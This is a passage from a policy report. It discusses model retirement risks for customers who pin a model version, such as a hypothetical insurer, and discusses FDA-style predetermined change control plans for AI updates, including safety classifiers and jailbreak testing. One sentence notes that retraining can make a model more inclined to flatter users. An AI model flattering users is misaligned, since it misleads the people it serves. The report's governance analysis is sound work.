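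### When an approved version is retired

A customer can pin a model version, but the provider can still retire it. Suppose an insurer has approved a claims assistant that is pinned to a dated version of GPT-5.5, with its own prompts, documents and access to policy records. OpenAI then announces that it will retire that version in 90 days. The insurer has changed nothing and its evidence about the system is still accurate, but the system will stop working when OpenAI retires the version.

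OpenAI's tests of a successor would not be enough to renew the insurer's approval. They might show that the new model is better at reasoning and harder to jailbreak, but they would not show whether it follows the insurer's prompts or reads its policy documents correctly. In Srivastava's terms, replacing the model would probably be a major change, and the insurer would have to repeat any test that depends critically on the model. If testing takes 60 days and the review another 45, the insurer will have no approved assistant for the last 15 of those 105 days.

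The insurer could avoid the gap by giving its approval an expiry date well before the model's expected retirement, keeping a fixed set of test cases, and running them on each successor as soon as it appears. It could also negotiate a longer notice period in its contract. If it needs the same model for many years, it may prefer one whose weights it can download, but then it must find and repair faults without the developer's help.

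Even a well-prepared customer can move to the successor only if it is available. GPT-5.6 was limited to selected partners for its first 13 days, and the government could have kept it restricted for longer. A sudden withdrawal is worse than a retirement because customers get no notice, as happened when Fable 5 customers lost access in June 2026. An insurer that cannot stop processing claims therefore needs a tested fallback, such as an approved model from another company or enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

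Developers have good reasons to retire old models, which occupy expensive hardware and sometimes have weaker safeguards than their successors. But a developer that urges customers to test carefully should give them enough time to do it, and should tell them which behaviours have changed so they know what to test first.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress confirmed this power in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on its use for AI software. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

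- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the performance required and how the manufacturer will release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If an update fails the required tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

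For example, a plan for software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable might let the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects as many real emergencies. The plan would not cover a new version meant to predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, because doctors would use that version for a different purpose, which the original tests would not support.

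This approach avoids two of the problems described above, because the manufacturer decides what counts as a minor change before it has a finished update to sell, and the regulator considers how the planned changes combine. The GPT-4o update would have been a good candidate for this kind of assessment.

The comparison with medical devices fails for most changes to a frontier model's weights. A medical device has a stated purpose, and testers can compare its output with what happened to patients. People use a general model for thousands of purposes, and one round of training can make it better at programming but also better at cyberattacks or more inclined to flatter users. The developer cannot list those effects in advance, and the unexpected ones are often the most important. Users also rarely try to make a medical device cause harm, whereas a jailbreak can undermine a language model's test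 results even without an update.

Plans of this kind suit the parts of a system that have a narrow job. A developer could obtain approval to retrain a classifier every week on condition that it blocks at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of attacks and no more than 2 per cent of a fixed set of honest requests. The plan would also need to specify fresh attacks, since a classifier trained every week against the same set would learn that set. Someone other than the team that retrains the classifier would need to approve the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan from outside, but an AI developer that approved its own plan would be permitting changes that nobody else had examined.
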